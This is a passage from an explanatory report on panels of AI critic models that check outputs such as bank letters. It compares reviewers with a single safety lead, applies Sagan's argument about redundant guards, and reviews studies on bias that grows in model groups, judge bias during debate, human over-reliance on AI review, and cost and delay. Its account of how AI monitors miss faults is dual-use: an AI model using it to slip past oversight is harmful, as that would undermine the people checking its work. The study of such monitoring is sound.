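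Adding reviewers was much less effective than having a safety lead. The researchers tried giving each coder a reviewer, having the coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. They then repeated all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None reliably closed the gap. A reviewer in these teams could only approve or reject one coder's part, whereas the safety lead was responsible for the finished product and could change any file.

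These agents were building software together, not reviewing a finished letter, but a panel of specialised critics has the same boundaries by design. The misread payslip gets through because no critic is assigned to check it. The equivalent of a safety lead would be a critic with a broad brief that reads the whole file and can stop the letter for any reason.

### Sagan's argument about guards

The political scientist Scott Sagan made a related argument about people in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). US nuclear sites hurried to add guards after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Sagan gave three reasons why the extra guards could make the sites less secure.

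- *Common-mode error*: an added part can bring down the whole system. Another engine makes an aircraft less likely to lose all power but more likely to have an engine fire. Another guard might be working for the attackers.
- *Shirking*: guards make less effort if they expect others to do the work.
- *Overcompensation*: people who feel safer take more risks.

In a common-mode error, the added critic causes the damage, whereas critics with shared blind spots only fail to help. For example, a panel may be unable to release a letter until every critic has replied. If three critics are each available 99% of the time and fail independently, all three are available only 97% of the time. A critic that can edit letters is more dangerous because its mistakes go straight into the output.

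How much harm shirking does depends on how quickly it grows. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off the effectiveness of every guard. In a reply to Sagan, Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each addition. If $n$ guards each have effectiveness $e$ and act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-(1-e)^n$, which gives these results:

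| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Multiplies by 0.85 | Multiplies by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, adding a third guard does slight harm and adding a sixth makes the whole force useless. Under the mildest assumption, extra guards keep helping. Bunn pointed out that no public data showed which assumption was right, and that Sagan had not advised against hiring more guards. The formula also leaves out some advantages of a larger force, such as being able to assign two people to any task where one traitor could cause a catastrophe. Bunn proposed settling the question with mock attacks, which are similar to testing a panel of critics with planted faults.

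*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) presents a computer simulation of Sagan's three mechanisms. Common-mode errors made security fall as guards were added, and shirking made that effect worse. Overcompensation didn't reduce security by itself, but it left the system more vulnerable to a common-mode error. The simulation shows what Sagan's assumptions imply, but it uses no data on how real guards behave.

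The anecdotal evidence is just as inconclusive. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people had reviewed before it crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers contributed to the failure, but a smaller group might also have missed the switches.

Shirking depends on knowing that others are checking. A bank can run its AI critics separately and leave the other critics out of each prompt, so that no critic can rely on the others. This doesn't prevent shirking by the employee who signs the letter, who knows that three critics have already passed it.

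### Bias that grows in a group

A group of models can treat people more unequally than any of its members does alone. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, tested this with ten models from five companies, arranged in groups of three. Twelve groups predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and eight predicted whether a German bank customer was a high credit risk. In one format, the models built on each other's answers from the start, while in the other, each wrote a draft before reading the others'. Each group discussed its answer until all three models agreed, for up to five rounds.

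The researchers compared results for men and women on accuracy, precision, F1, true-positive rate, false-positive rate, and a measure that combines those two rates. The two rates test whether error rates are equal, and precision is the yes-or-no version of calibration. The researchers did not measure demographic parity. The outcomes varied, as three of the income groups show.

| Gap in accuracy between men and women, each model alone | Group, building on answers | Group, independent drafts first |
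|---|---|---|
| 10.9, 10.8 and 11.5 points | 13.3 | 13.6 |
| 9.5, 10.8 and 10.9 points | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| 10.9, 15.8 and 8.0 points | 8.0 | 9.9 |

Madigan and colleagues then compared every group with each of its members. On five of the six measures, the median change was a reduction in bias, so the group was less biased than the member in at least half of the comparisons. On the sixth, precision, the gap grew by a median of 6% on the income task and 10% on the credit task. But in the worst 5% of comparisons, the accuracy gap grew by at least 38% on income and 45% on credit, and the precision gap more than doubled on both tasks.

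These extremes come from few cases. Twelve groups of three models, each using two formats, give at most 72 comparisons on the income task. Percentage changes also look large when the starting gap is small, since a rise from one point to three is an increase of 200%. If a third of the 488 people in the income test were women, an accuracy gap would have a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the two-point rise in the first group could be chance. Testing the same people each time does make the comparison somewhat more precise. The study is a good reason to test a group as a whole, but it doesn't show that groups are usually more biased.

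None of these models had the job of checking for unfairness, and all three answered the same question. In a panel with a fairness critic, unfairness can still enter after that critic has reported. Suppose the generator's drafts treat two groups alike, but the risk critic challenges approvals more often in one group, and the generator reverses them. A fairness critic that tested only the drafts would find nothing wrong. It needs to compare the final decisions for both groups, after the panel and the judge have finished.

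Panels can also strengthen models' biases as judges, such as a preference for the first answer or the longer one. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often a verdict stayed the same after they swapped the order of two answers, lengthened one, mentioned that most people preferred one, or asked the judge to reason first. With DeepSeek-V3 as both judge and critic, 82% of verdicts stayed the same after a swap in order before any debate, but only 72% did after one round. Two more rounds didn't restore the earlier level. Consistency fell after the first round in every pairing of judge and critic.

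A judge that read several independent verdicts without debating them stayed about as consistent as a single judge. When GPT-4o-mini read four verdicts and wrote its own, consistency under swapping rose from 79% to 85% on one of the two tests. Ma and colleagues also tried a critic whose design removes the preference for a particular position. After three rounds of debate with that critic, GPT-4o-mini reached 83% on the other test, compared with 65% when it debated a copy of itself.

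The measure counts every changed verdict as bias, including changes that would have happened if the judge had read the same prompt again. Debate may add some of these random changes, especially because the experiment encouraged the critic to disagree. None of the four biases concerns unfair treatment of people, but they could affect a fairness critic that compares two applicants. That critic should see each pair in both orders and report separately to the judge.

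### The person who reads the findings

A panel's false alarms take up the time of the employee who has to check every flagged output. In the earlier comparison on 10,000 outputs, one critic flagged 630 and a three-critic veto flagged about 1,580. At an assumed five minutes each, checking them would take about 53 hours with one critic and 132 with the panel. The panel catches 40 more faulty outputs, so each extra catch takes about two more hours of checking.

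People don't act on everything they read, either. Baumann and colleagues describe a trial at ICLR 2025 in which an AI system gave reviewers feedback on their reviews, and 27% of those who received it made changes. At AAAI-26, survey respondents preferred AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria, but judged the AI reviews more likely to overemphasise minor problems. A long list of minor findings can hide the problem that makes a letter unlawful, so the judge should put serious findings first.

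The opposite danger is that the employee trusts the panel and stops checking. Baumann and colleagues cite evidence from other fields that people rely too heavily on AI suggestions, and that seeing AI output changes what they produce. Agreement among critics may strengthen this effect, although a unanimous panel can be wrong, as Kohli found with nine judges.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges who read AI debates were less confident in their verdicts than their accuracy justified, while GPT-4-Turbo, judging the same transcripts, was too confident. But an employee who sees three approvals has no argument to weigh, and may take the approvals as permission to sign.

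NeurIPS, another large AI conference, is running a more direct test in 2026. It randomly assigns reviewers to work alone, with open-ended AI help, or with structured AI help, and senior reviewers then judge the reviews without knowing what help each reviewer had. A bank could run a smaller version by having employees decide on some letters before they see the critics' findings. It could also plant faults in letters marked as passed by all three critics and count how many the employees catch.

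### Calls, tokens and delay

Yang and colleagues give the most detailed costs, for the same mathematics problems. The evaluator in the table is an outside check on whether a submitted answer is right, and the system receives the result.

| Arrangement | Problems solved | Tokens per problem | Evaluator calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 56.8% | 18,385 | 1.00 |
| Single agent with retries | 78.8% | 48,123 | 1.69 |
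| Pipeline with one reviewer | 85.2% | 400,351 | 2.19 |
| Shared discussion among three peers | 89.2% | 616,499 | 1.35 |

The pipeline used eight times as many tokens as the single agent that could retry, and the discussion used thirteen times as many. In both cases, each extra problem solved took about 5.5 million tokens. More attempts by the single agent might have been a better use of some of those tokens, but the experiment didn't test the single agent at an equal token budget.

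The discussion looks better when the outside check is expensive, such as a lawyer reading every submission. Per problem, it needed 0.34 fewer checks than the single agent but used about 568,000 more tokens. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, the saving in checks alone would cover the extra tokens if each check cost more than about $1.70. On easy problems the discussion added at most about two percentage points, so a bank could send routine letters to one critic and keep the panel for difficult ones.

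Delay depends on whether the critics work at the same time. Three independent critics can read a letter in parallel, and the judge waits for the slowest. If each has a 10% chance of taking more than a minute, the judge has a 27% chance of waiting that long. Debate takes longer because each side has to wait for the other's reply. The ten-step debate about corporate borrowers took about 80 seconds longer than a single agent did. That delay hardly matters for a refusal letter that the bank has 30 days to send, but it would be too long for approving a card payment while the customer waits.
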